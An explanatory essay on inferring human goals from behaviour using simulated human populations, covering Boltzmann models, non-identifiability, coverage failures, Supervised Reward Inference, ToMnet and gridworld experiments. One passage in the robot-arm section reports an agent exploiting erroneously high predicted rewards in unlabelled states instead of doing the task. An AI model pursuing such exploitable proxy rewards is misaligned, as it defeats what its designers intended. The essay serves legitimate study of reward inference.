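# When simulated human populations fail to cover real humans in intent inference

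## Inferring goals from behaviour, and why simulated people are used

Goal inference, or intent inference, means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do or say. AI systems that help people have to do this because users rarely say everything they want. One way to build such a system is to train it on simulated people, which are programs that pursue goals their designers gave them in a virtual world. The trained system then observes a real person and infers a goal. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated people's behaviour resembled the real person's.

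An example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, shows why the resemblance matters. Alice sets out for lunch along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but on the way she passes a doughnut shop, goes in and eats there. She may have wanted the café and given in to temptation, or she may have wanted doughnuts all along and not known that the shop has a branch nearer to where she started. Her steps are the same in both cases, but her planning and beliefs differ, so an observer has to make assumptions about them before inferring her goal.

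### The human model

Researchers usually represent such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (such as where Alice is standing), a set of actions (the steps open to her) and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to states and actions according to how much the person wants them. A goal such as eating at the café is a simple reward function, and recovering a reward function from behaviour is called reward inference. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The human model links goals to policies by giving the probability of each action for a person with a given goal in a given situation.

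The most common human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; g))

Here Q(s, a; g) is the total reward a person with goal g can expect if they take action a in state s and act well from then on. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best action.

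In this example, if Alice wants the café, walking on past the shop door is worth 2 to her and going in is worth 1. If she wants doughnuts, the values are swapped. With β = 1, a person who wants the café walks on with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability is 95%.

An observer can invert this model with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the prior probability of the goal times the probability of the action under that goal. Suppose the two goals started out equally likely, and three observers see Alice go in. The first assumes β = 3 and is 95% sure that she wanted doughnuts. The second assumes β = 1 and is 73% sure. The third agrees with the first that doughnut lovers go in 95% of the time, but thinks that people bound for the café give in to temptation and go in 60% of the time, and so is only 61% sure.

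Inferring a goal from an action always requires the probability of that action under each possible goal, which a human model supplies. A neural network trained on examples has no explicit formula for these probabilities, but it learns an implicit human model from the behaviour in the examples.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer cannot learn both the human model and the goal from behaviour without further assumptions, however long they watch. They describe a person as a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, paired with a reward function R. The observer sees the resulting policy, π = p(R). The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that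 returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour does not rule out any reward function. More data would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out absurd planners like that one. For any sensible pair (p, R), we can define a planner −p that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who competently pursues R behaves identically to someone who pursues its exact opposite with complete incompetence. The second description is longer by little more than two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are probably simpler than the sensible one. In one, the person wants nothing and simply follows π. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann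 argue that a faithful account of someone's biases would be much longer than these, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This part of their argument is informal, but it is hard to see what would overturn it.

They also offer a less contrived example, in which opposite goals produce the same action. A poker player holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, and calls when her opponent bets with great confidence. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards.

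So the observer has to bring in assumptions from outside the data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe the two usual ways of doing this. One is to assume that people are close to optimal, which rules out someone who wants −R but is bad at pursuing it. The other is to learn how people plan from tasks whose goals are known, then apply that to tasks whose goals are unknown. Both ways require people to plan alike across similar tasks.

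Assuming near-optimality is easy, but the resulting inferences can be badly wrong when people err in a consistent direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases and inferred their rewards with a Boltzmann model. The results were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. With the correct model of the bias, however, biased behaviour often revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a simulated motorway merge, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four candidate reward functions, so their driving revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead acted differently depending on how much they cared about speed, and their driving supplied about half of the information needed to identify the reward. In many cases, a model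 with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still produced better inferences than the Boltzmann model. This is encouraging for anyone who builds simulated people, because no simulation will match real people exactly.

Learning from known goals avoids guessing the bias in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach furthest. It uses no explicit human model and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. This works provided that the behaviour seen in use comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

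### Why the people in the training data are simulated

This kind of training needs many examples of behaviour, each labelled with the correct goal, and real people do not provide them. Asking people what they want helps less than it seems to because, as Chan and colleagues point out, biases may distort their reports as well as their actions, and experimenters would then go on believing the wrong answer. Experimenters also cannot instruct a participant to be short-sighted but otherwise rational. Larger datasets have not solved the problem. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians because recordings of real movement have no labels for beliefs or desires. Without labels, nobody can tell whether a network has inferred a desire or only something correlated with it.

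A program's goal is known because its designer set it. Programs also cost little to run and can act millions of times. In most of their robot-arm experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues trained on 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, or 128,000 demonstrations in total. Few laboratories could collect that many from volunteers.

With this much data, one network can train on many simulated people and goals and then infer a new person's goal from a few observations without further training. This approach is called meta-learned goal inference. An early example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It takes a few past episodes of an unfamiliar agent in a small grid of squares and predicts what that agent will do next.

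The point of observing people on tasks with known goals was to find out how they plan. Replacing the people with programs loses that information, because the designers write the planning themselves and the network learns the designers' account of it.

### Noise, bias and planning limits

That account has to specify what random mistakes a simulated person makes, what systematic biases they have, and how much they reason before acting.

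The simplest kind of noise is the random slip, where the simulated person takes a random action with some fixed probability. Schwarzer and colleagues have a robot arm that reaches for its target in this way. Slips ignore consequences, so a slip is as likely to take someone off a cliff as slightly out of their way. Boltzmann noise makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Both kinds of noise make each mistake independent of earlier ones, whereas real people repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes route A to work four days running although route B is shorter. Even if the observer already knows the goal, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on day five, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential rule to whole policies rather than single trips, so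 that a person has one settled way of behaving and four days on route A make a fifth likely.

A habit is not necessarily a mistake. In *GRAIL* (2026), simulated agents consistently favoured one of several equally short routes to each goal. A recogniser built on generic optimal behaviour could not reliably tell the goals apart. Three versions fitted to the agents' habits identified every goal from the first 20 to 40% of the route.

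Biases lean in a particular direction. Chan and colleagues produce theirs by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A lower γ models a short-sighted person, who cares little about later rewards. Shifting the probabilities P towards good outcomes models an optimist, and reshaping r can model someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains.

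Hyperbolic discounting makes preferences flip as time passes. In a common version, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. If both rewards are moved 30 days later, the order reverses, because $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44 now and $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23. Alice's turn into the doughnut shop can be such a flip. Evans and colleagues call a planner naive if, like Alice, they do not foresee the flip. A sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

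People with false beliefs may reason well from a wrong picture of the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, mention a driver who skids on an icy road but whose steering may have been right for the road as they imagined it. Doering and colleagues give their pedestrians 24 places to visit, all open, and make some pedestrians believe that certain places are closed. People may also overlook an option. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes the shopper compared the two packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

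Planning limits affect how a person works out what to do. A person with a short horizon counts only the rewards within the next few steps. Chan and colleagues use a gridworld (a small map of squares) in which someone who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward and never considers a more distant one, however large. The Boltzmann observer wrongly infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more.

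A search budget instead caps the number of future states that a person explores before acting. The simulated planners in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) search up to such a cap, carry out the partial plan, and plan again when it runs out. One planner's goal is a gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it needed to fetch two other keys first, and it never gets the gem. An observer who expects competent planning would have trouble inferring that the gem was its goal. A single human model can also have both a Boltzmann β and a search budget, as in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024).

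### Coverage, and how it fails

The simulated population consists of the human models that generate the training behaviour and the share of each. Coverage is the degree to which this population gives realistic probability to the ways real people act on their goals. A coverage failure is an inference that is wrong or overconfident because a real person acts in a way that is missing from the simulated population or too rare in it.

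A model needs to do more than give real behaviour a probability above zero. Freedman and colleagues observe that when someone makes a choice the model treats as impossible, the model is plainly wrong and the system can fall back on safe behaviour. But a Boltzmann model gives every available action some probability, so it can explain any behaviour as chance. Its errors are therefore seldom obvious, and the system may continue to act confidently on a mistaken inference.

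The most obvious failure is that the simulated population leaves out a kind of person. ToMnet's simplest experiment shows how much an observer's predictions depend on the population it was trained on. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, each agent nearly always repeated a single action, while in another, the agents mixed their actions. After an agent moves up once, Bayes' rule puts the chance of another upward move at 96% for the first population and 25% for the second. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal answer for whichever population it had trained on, and that it applied the same expectations to agents from populations it hadn't trained on. When trained on a mixture of populations, it learned to allow for the difference.

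A simulated population can also include a kind of person but make them too rare. Suppose Alice eats at the doughnut shop three days in a row, and that 30% of people who prefer the café have a fixed habit of stopping at the doughnut shop anyway. Everyone else follows the Boltzmann model with β = 3, and the two preferences start out equally likely. The correct probability that Alice prefers the café is about 26%. If only 1% of the simulated people who prefer the café have the habit, the inferred probability drops to about 1%. If none of them do, it drops to roughly one in 8,000. In Evans and colleagues' model, the inference also depended on how common each kind of person was. After two lunches at the doughnut shop and one at the café, the model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of human judges drew the same conclusion. The model's probability rose when the researchers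 made very noisy people rarer in the prior.

Finally, a simulation may include the right people in the right numbers but not put them in the situations that real people reach. For example, if every training puzzle contains spare keys, the population may have plenty of small-budget planners, but none of them ever gets stuck. When a real player wastes a last key, the network has no example of how a person with a small budget behaves afterwards. This can happen even if the simulated players match real people well on the simulated tasks, because, as Shah and colleagues note, people probably use different rules of thumb, and so show different biases, on different tasks. The designers would need to add puzzles in which a wasted key matters, because more simulated players of the same kinds would not fill the gap.

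## What a goal-inference network learns from its simulated demonstrators

Supervised Reward Inference, the method Schwarzer and colleagues developed, has no explicit human model, so any assumptions it makes about people come from its training examples. That makes it a good case for working out exactly what the method learns from them.

### The training loop

The designers first sample a goal, such as a point above a table that a robot hand should reach. They run a simulated demonstrator with that goal and record its trajectories, which are sequences of observed positions without the actions that produced them. Separately, they sample states from across the workspace and label each with its reward under the goal. Each task consists of one goal, its trajectories and its labelled states.

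Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks (16 in the robot experiments) and pick some trajectories from each.
2. Encode the trajectories. One network turns each trajectory into a list of 100 numbers, and another combines these lists into a single list of 256 numbers, called the task embedding.
3. Predict rewards. A further network takes the task embedding and a labelled state, and outputs a reward for that state.
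4. Square the difference between each prediction and its label, average the squares, and adjust the weights of all the networks to make the average smaller.

The labelled states do not have to appear in the trajectories. This helps when a demonstrator only points at a goal, because the pointing movement passes through few of the states a robot would need to know about.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed. The network takes a few trajectories from a new demonstrator and outputs a reward function. A reinforcement-learning agent then learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward under that function.

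### Why squared error produces the posterior mean

Take one set of trajectories t and one state s. Many training tasks could have produced t, and they may give s different rewards. Let m be the average of those rewards, E[R(s) | t]. If the network predicts x, its expected squared error is

E[(x − R(s))² | t] = (x − m)² + Var(R(s) | t)

The variance does not depend on x, so the best prediction is x = m. If there are finitely many goals, and R_g(s) is the reward of s under goal g, then

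m = Σ_g P(g | t) R_g(s)

This is the posterior mean, the average reward weighted by how probable each goal is given the behaviour. If the designers draw goals and human models independently, Bayes' rule gives those probabilities as

P(g | t) ∝ P(g) Σ_h P(h) P(t | g, h)

Here h runs over the human models in the simulated population, and P(h) is each model's share of that population. The designers chose everything on the right-hand side: how common each goal is, how common each kind of person is, and how each kind acts. The network never receives these numbers, but the predictions that follow from them have the lowest error.

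Acting on the mean reward is enough to maximize expected return. Return is the discounted sum of rewards, so a policy's average return over the possible reward functions equals its return under the average reward function. But averaging loses information. The prediction is 0.5 both for a state that is certainly worth 0.5 and for a state that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A system that receives only the prediction can't distinguish these cases or determine whether it should ask the person.

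### The theorem and its conditions

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows without limit, the predicted rewards converge uniformly to the posterior mean, so the largest error over all relevant states and trajectories shrinks to zero. A policy that is optimal for the predicted rewards then approaches the best return achievable from the same limited observations. If no predicted reward is off by more than δ, the loss in expected return is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The factor of 2 appears because errors can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse. With γ = 0.9, the value in the robot experiments, reward errors of up to 0.01 reduce expected return by at most 0.2.

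The proof needs several assumptions:

- States, observations, actions and network weights lie in compact sets (closed and bounded ones, in the usual cases), the network's output varies continuously with its inputs, and returns are bounded.
- Training uses squared error and finds the weights with the lowest possible error on the training data.
- The network is large enough to represent the posterior mean.
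- The labelled states cover every state that the system could reach.

Real training can fall short of these conditions, particularly the requirement to find the best possible weights. But the most important condition for coverage is that trajectories lie within the support of the training behaviour, roughly the trajectories that the simulated population can produce, because the convergence holds only there. The trajectories in use also have to come from the same distribution as those in training.

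If a real person does something that no simulated person could do, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. A real person may also do something that simulated people do, but with a different goal. In that case the trajectory is inside the support and the network still converges, but to the posterior for a simulated person, so more training only makes its error about the real person more consistent.

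### Five left turns

Suppose people have one of two equally likely goals, A or B. At each junction, simulated people turn left with probability 0.9 if they want A and 0.1 if they want B. A real person, Ben, turns left with probability 0.5 if he wants A and 0.6 if he wants B. A left turn by Ben is therefore weak evidence for B.

Ben turns left five times. The network trained on the simulated people gives A a probability of

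0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) = 0.99998

The correct value for Ben is

0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 0.29

This does not require a freak event. When Ben wants B, he starts with five left turns about 8% of the time.

Adding a few people like Ben to the simulated population barely helps. If they make up 5% of it, the probability of five left turns is 0.95 × 0.9⁵ + 0.05 × 0.5⁵ = 0.5625 under A and 0.95 × 0.1⁵ + 0.05 × 0.6⁵ = 0.0039 under B, so the network still gives A a probability of 0.993. Five left turns are typical of an ordinary person who wants A, so they reduce the probability that this person is like Ben from 5% to about 1%. People like Ben would have to make up about 93% of the population before the network gave the two goals equal probability.

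The 0.993 figure is correct for the population as a whole. If 5% of real users were like Ben, 99.3% of the users who turned left five times would want A. The network's average accuracy on them would be high, and nearly all of its mistakes would be about people like Ben. A designer who checked only the average would not notice the problem.

Evidence about Ben himself helps. Suppose the network first receives an episode in which he turns left five times, labeled with his goal, B. An ordinary person who wants B does this once in 100,000 times, so the probability that Ben belongs to the unusual 5% rises to 99.8%. When he turns left five times on a new task, the network gives A a probability of about 0.30, close to the correct value. This works only if each simulated person in the training data acts first on a known goal and then on an unknown one, and if some of them are like Ben. If every simulated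 person were ordinary, the labeled episode would leave the probability of A at 0.99998.

Including a type of person in the population is therefore not enough if the system cannot recognize a person of that type. Longer observation sometimes makes the type recognizable, even when the person's goal is unknown. If Ben turns left six times out of ten, a network trained only on ordinary people gives A a probability of 0.988. If people like Ben make up 5% of the training population, the network gives 0.62, closer to the correct value of 0.45. Ordinary people rarely mix their turns so evenly, so the mix is evidence of Ben's type that five left turns in a row do not provide.

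### Robot arms and scripted demonstrators

Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the reach task, the hand has to get to a point in space, and in the pick-place task, it has to carry an object to one. Programs that knew the goal produced five classes of demonstration, most of them poor examples of how to do the task.

| Class | What the demonstrator does | Usual number of demonstrations per task |
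|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Starts at a random position and reaches towards the goal for 50 timesteps | 100 |
| Noisy | Starts at the usual position and reaches for the goal for 150 timesteps, but at each timestep may head for a random place instead | 100 |
| Noisy Gesture | Makes the same random errors from a random starting position, for 50 timesteps | 100 |
| Psychic | Reaches without noise for a wrong point, shifted from the goal by a fixed rule | 1 |
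| Hard | Draws a circle around the goal's mirror image | 10 |

Each of the usual 1,280 training tasks also had 10,000 labelled states. The score is goal proximity averaged over the whole attempt. Proximity is 1 when the hand or object is at the goal, 0 when it is as far away as at the start, and negative when it is further away.

In the pick-place task, Supervised Reward Inference scored 0.822 from gestures, although the demonstrator never picked anything up. An agent trained on the true reward scored 0.903. On the reach task with Hard demonstrations, they scored 0.930 and 0.957 respectively. Three standard imitation-learning methods scored about zero on pick-place with gestures, and between −0.93 and −1.81 on reach with Hard demonstrations, because they copied a movement around the wrong place. These methods learned each task separately and had no reward labels, so the comparison shows the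 benefit of labelled tasks more than the merits of one algorithm. Shah and colleagues' method is a fairer comparison because it also learns from known rewards, and Supervised Reward Inference scored close to the maximum on their gridworld benchmark.

The Psychic demonstrations show why systematic errors can be harmless. The demonstrator reaches for the point o + α(g − o), where g is the goal, o is the centre of the table and α is a fixed number. As long as α is not zero, the goal can be calculated from the point the demonstrator reaches for. A single demonstration was enough for nearly optimal behaviour. Random noise, by contrast, destroys information, and scores fell as the noise increased.

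Some failures were unrelated to the demonstrators. When the labelled states left out regions that the reinforcement-learning agent might explore, the network could mistakenly predict high rewards there, and the agent learned to collect those rewards instead of doing the task. Pick-place was particularly difficult because the network used its limited capacity to predict the large reward for success, at the expense of the smaller rewards for approaching and grasping the object. Agents trained on its predictions often failed to pick up the object. The researchers dealt with this by gradually raising the share of pick-place states in the training data from 5% to 20%.

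The demonstrations seem to have been clear enough, judging by a variant of the method that predicts the goal's position instead of its rewards. With only 80 training tasks and Hard demonstrations, this variant scored 0.764 on pick-place, while the reward-predicting version scored 0.502 even with 10,000 labelled states per task. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors in the predicted reward, which can completely change the best policy. Designers can reduce these errors by labelling more states, since a simulator can compute the reward anywhere. Filling a gap in the simulated population is harder, because designers first have to find out how real people behave.

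The experiments do not test that second problem. Every demonstration in the paper, including those in its appendices, came from a program, and no trained network was given a kind of demonstration it had not seen in training. The good scores therefore show that a network can learn to interpret very odd behaviour if the same odd behaviour appears in training and in use.

In the Psychic class, a demonstrator with α = −1 reaches for the goal's mirror image on the opposite side of the table. Because the possible goals are spread symmetrically around the centre, a competent person reaching straight for a goal moves exactly as a mirrored demonstrator with the opposite goal would. An ideal network trained only on mirrored demonstrators would therefore infer, with complete confidence, that a competent person's goal was on the wrong side of the table. This is a physical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's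 two planners, which behave identically but have opposite goals. If half of the training demonstrators were mirrored and half were competent, one demonstration would leave two goals equally likely. The variant that predicts a position would then output their average, in the middle of the table, which is neither goal.

For simple tasks, real people may be able to supply the demonstrations instead of simulated ones. On the reach task with Hard demonstrations, 80 tasks with 1,000 labelled states each were enough for a score of 0.792. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect enough data by hand for tasks this simple. The same amount of data gave a score of only 0.269 on pick-place, which needed far more.

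### The theory-of-mind network

ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018, had already applied the same idea, but it predicted behaviour instead of rewards. Its character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. A mental-state network processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction network combines the two outputs to predict the agent's probable next action, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit.

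Rabinowitz and colleagues call the trained weights a general theory of mind, which works as a prior over agents. They call the summary of a particular agent's past an agent-specific theory of mind, which works as a posterior. Ben's case needed this separation because evidence from earlier tasks had to carry over to a new one.

In one experiment, agents in an 11-by-11 grid each preferred one of four objects and planned the route that maximised their reward. Most agents received a very small penalty for each step, but for 20% of them the penalty was so large that they generally took the nearest object. ToMnet could often identify which of these two types an agent was from a single episode. If an agent had walked a long way to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object again from anywhere in the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's estimate of its preference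 was less certain, and it predicted that the agent would again take something close.

One episode could be enough to reveal an agent's type here, even when its goal was unknown, because an agent that is heavily penalised for each step has little reason to walk past a nearer object. It helped that the unusual type was common in training and that some of the grids brought out behaviour that only one type would show.

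A further experiment used agents that were trained neural networks. Some couldn't see the maze, some saw only a small window around them and had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left. So a network can learn more than its designers knowingly put into the population, at least when the simulated people learned their behaviour instead of following a script. However, the 120 new agents were of the same three kinds as the training agents and differed from them only in the random seeds of their training.

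Networks can learn to infer goals without being trained to predict them. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper that could open a shortcut in a wall, at a small cost, for an agent walking to one of four goals. The helper first observed the opening steps of four earlier episodes by the same agent. It was trained only on a reward that depended on the agent's success. Without the earlier episodes, it scored −4.82 on average, while a helper that received the true goal scored −4.48. Observing the episodes raised the score to −4.66, and the helper's internal summaries of the agents clustered by goal. Training it beforehand to predict the agents' actions or goals raised the score to −4.59, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between −4.82 and −4.48. All the agents had learned to take the shortest route, so the helper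 implicitly modeled people as efficient walkers.

### How closely trained networks match the Bayesian ideal

Rabinowitz and colleagues considered it unsurprising that ToMnet approximated Bayesian inference, given what was known about meta-learning. Ortega, Wang, Rowland and colleagues set out the general theory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). When a designer repeatedly samples a task and then samples data from it, the examples that share a given history come from the possible tasks in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. To predict well on those examples, a network has to behave as if it were applying the rule.

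In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether meta-trained networks match the ideal Bayesian solution on 14 problems small enough for them to compute it. Ten involved predicting the next observation in a random sequence, and four involved choosing between two options with unknown payouts. The networks behaved almost identically to the ideal solutions, and training runs from different starting weights converged to the same behaviour. The networks' internal states also largely corresponded to the quantities that a Bayesian solution has to track. The researchers note that the result depends on the network being able to represent the ideal solution and on training reaching it, and that either condition may fail in more complex problems.

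Even a system that does exact Bayesian inference can do worse if its assumptions are wrong. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of zeros and ones whose statistics changed abruptly at hidden moments. A network trained on one rule for the timing of the changes matched an exact Bayesian algorithm built for that rule. Another exact Bayesian algorithm did worse on the same sequences because it assumed a different rule.

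The same applies to the pedestrian simulator of Doering and colleagues. They compare their networks with a Bayesian observer and treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit. The observer's formula suits pedestrians who follow nearly the shortest route, as the simulated ones do, so the limit holds for people who walk that way. Doering and colleagues point out that strongly irrational routes would break the link between a person's movements and their goal.

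### Behaviour from outside the training population

When an input is unlike anything in training, a network may do worse than apply the wrong prior. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) trained a network to learn curves from a few points, using only curves made up of certain frequencies. When new curves also contained other frequencies, the network did not fit those parts at all. On simpler, linear problems, performance declined gradually as the new problems moved away from the training distribution. The convergence theorem does not help predict whether a network will fail sharply or decline gradually.

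Small departures from the training behaviour can be manageable. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022), a robot learned to interpret others from examples of its own behaviour. The researchers tested it on agents that had a smaller planning budget and took up to four times as long to find their targets. Training the network to infer beliefs as well as goals helped about as much with these agents as with agents like the robot itself. The slower agents still searched for their targets, but less efficiently, so their behaviour was much closer to the training behaviour than Ben's is.

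An explicit model of planning can help a system generalise. The benchmark *AGENT* (2021) compares an extended version of ToMnet with a Bayesian observer that has built-in representations of planning, objects and physics, on scenes modelled on research with infants. The Bayesian observer generalised better, both to new layouts of the same scenario and to new scenarios. Its advantage depends on the built-in model being right for the agents it observes, and it could draw wrong inferences about a real person with an unusual bias, as a network trained on a simulated population can.

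More varied training can also help a network generalise beyond its training distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to work out an unknown linear function from a few examples. With little variety in training, the networks learned a solution that worked only for functions from the training distribution. As the variety increased, they switched to one that worked for all linear functions. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses a simplified model of text in which a general solution appears first if the training tasks are varied enough, then gives way to one specialised for those tasks as the amount of data grows. The general solution lasts longer when the tasks are more varied. If goal inference works in the same way, training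 on more data from the same simulated people could make a network worse at inferring the goals of people unlike them.

Goal inference has a difficulty that these function-learning problems do not. A network can identify an unfamiliar function because it receives the inputs with their correct outputs, but when it infers a goal, it receives only the behaviour. Suppose the designers make the simulated population as varied as possible by drawing each person's probability of turning left evenly from 0 to 1, separately for A and for B. The population now covers Ben well. But people who tend to turn left when they want A are as common as people who tend to turn left when they want B, so five left turns leave each goal at exactly 50%. The network is no longer overconfident, but it has learned nothing about the goal. If it first receives five left turns on a task whose goal it knows to be B, then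 after five more on a new task it gives A a probability of 0.23, fairly close to the correct 0.29.

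## Twelve simulated demonstrators in a gridworld

In the robot-arm experiments, every network was tested on the same kind of demonstrator it was trained on. Earlier, in 2019, Shah and colleagues had trained a model on one kind of simulated person and used it to infer the rewards of twelve kinds. They wanted to know whether a system could learn people's biases from data, without its designers having to specify them. Their results also show how much worse the model does when the training data leaves out a kind of person.

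### The grids and the demonstrators

Each task is a random 14-by-14 map in which at least half the squares are open and the rest are walls. Seven squares carry a positive or negative reward, and the demonstrator can reach all of them from its starting square. On each turn it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Moves sometimes send it sideways instead, so walking beside a bad square is risky. A demonstrator that stays on a good square keeps collecting its reward, so the best plan is usually to walk to the most valuable square and stay there.

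Six of the demonstrators make no random mistakes:

- The optimal demonstrator plans perfectly.
- The naive hyperbolic discounter gives in to a smaller reward on the way to a large one, and stays there.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter avoids the smaller reward by a longer, more dangerous route.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a short distance ahead.
- The overconfident demonstrator underestimates how often moves fail and cuts close to bad squares.
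- The underconfident demonstrator overestimates how often moves fail and makes wide detours.

Each of the six also has a noisy version, which calculates the same values Q(s, a), including any bias, but chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

### Learning a planner and inverting it

Shah and colleagues model the demonstrator as a neural network, f, that takes a map w and a reward function r and outputs a policy. Its design imitates value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that starts with a rough value for every square and improves it by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. On a grid, a square's new value depends only on the squares around it, so a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights around every square, can compute the sums in this equation. A further operation picks the best action. The network repeats these steps ten times. Its weights determine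 the predicted result of each move, so it can learn an overconfident demonstrator's mistaken expectations.

The method has two steps, and both minimise the same loss L, which measures how far the network's policy is from the demonstrator's:

1. Learn the planner. On 7,000 tasks with known rewards, hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights θ: θ* = argmin L(f_θ(w, r), π).
2. Infer the reward. On 1,000 new tasks, hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards: r̂ = argmin L(f_θ*(w, r), π).

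The second step uses the planner to infer a reward function from the demonstrator's policy π. It starts with a guess at the reward of each square, calculates the policy the planner would produce, and compares that policy with π. Because every operation in the network is differentiable, gradients of the mismatch show how to change each square's reward to improve the match. After many small changes, the guess is a reward function under which the planner behaves like the demonstrator.

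Shah and colleagues then calculated the best policy for the inferred rewards and scored it by how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. To find out how much a wrong human model lowers this score, they trained the planner on optimal demonstrators or on Boltzmann demonstrators, a noisy version of the optimal ones, and ran the second step on all twelve kinds. The network and the inference method stayed the same, so differences in the scores come mainly from the behaviour used for training.

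They also tried a version that needs no known rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator. This version recovered 86.4% of the reward on average. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, it recovered 2.6%, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The failed version still predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 69% of the demonstrators' actions on average, compared with 61% for the version that started from optimal planning. Neither could be expected to approach 100%, because several actions are often equally good. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

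### What each mismatch cost

The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward recovered from each demonstrator, averaged over ten runs. The standard errors are at most about three percentage points. In the last column, an exact planning algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour replaces the learned network.

| Demonstrator | Trained on optimal | Trained on Boltzmann | Trained on the same kind | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
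|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 98.9 |
| Boltzmann (noisy optimal) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 48.0 |
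| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
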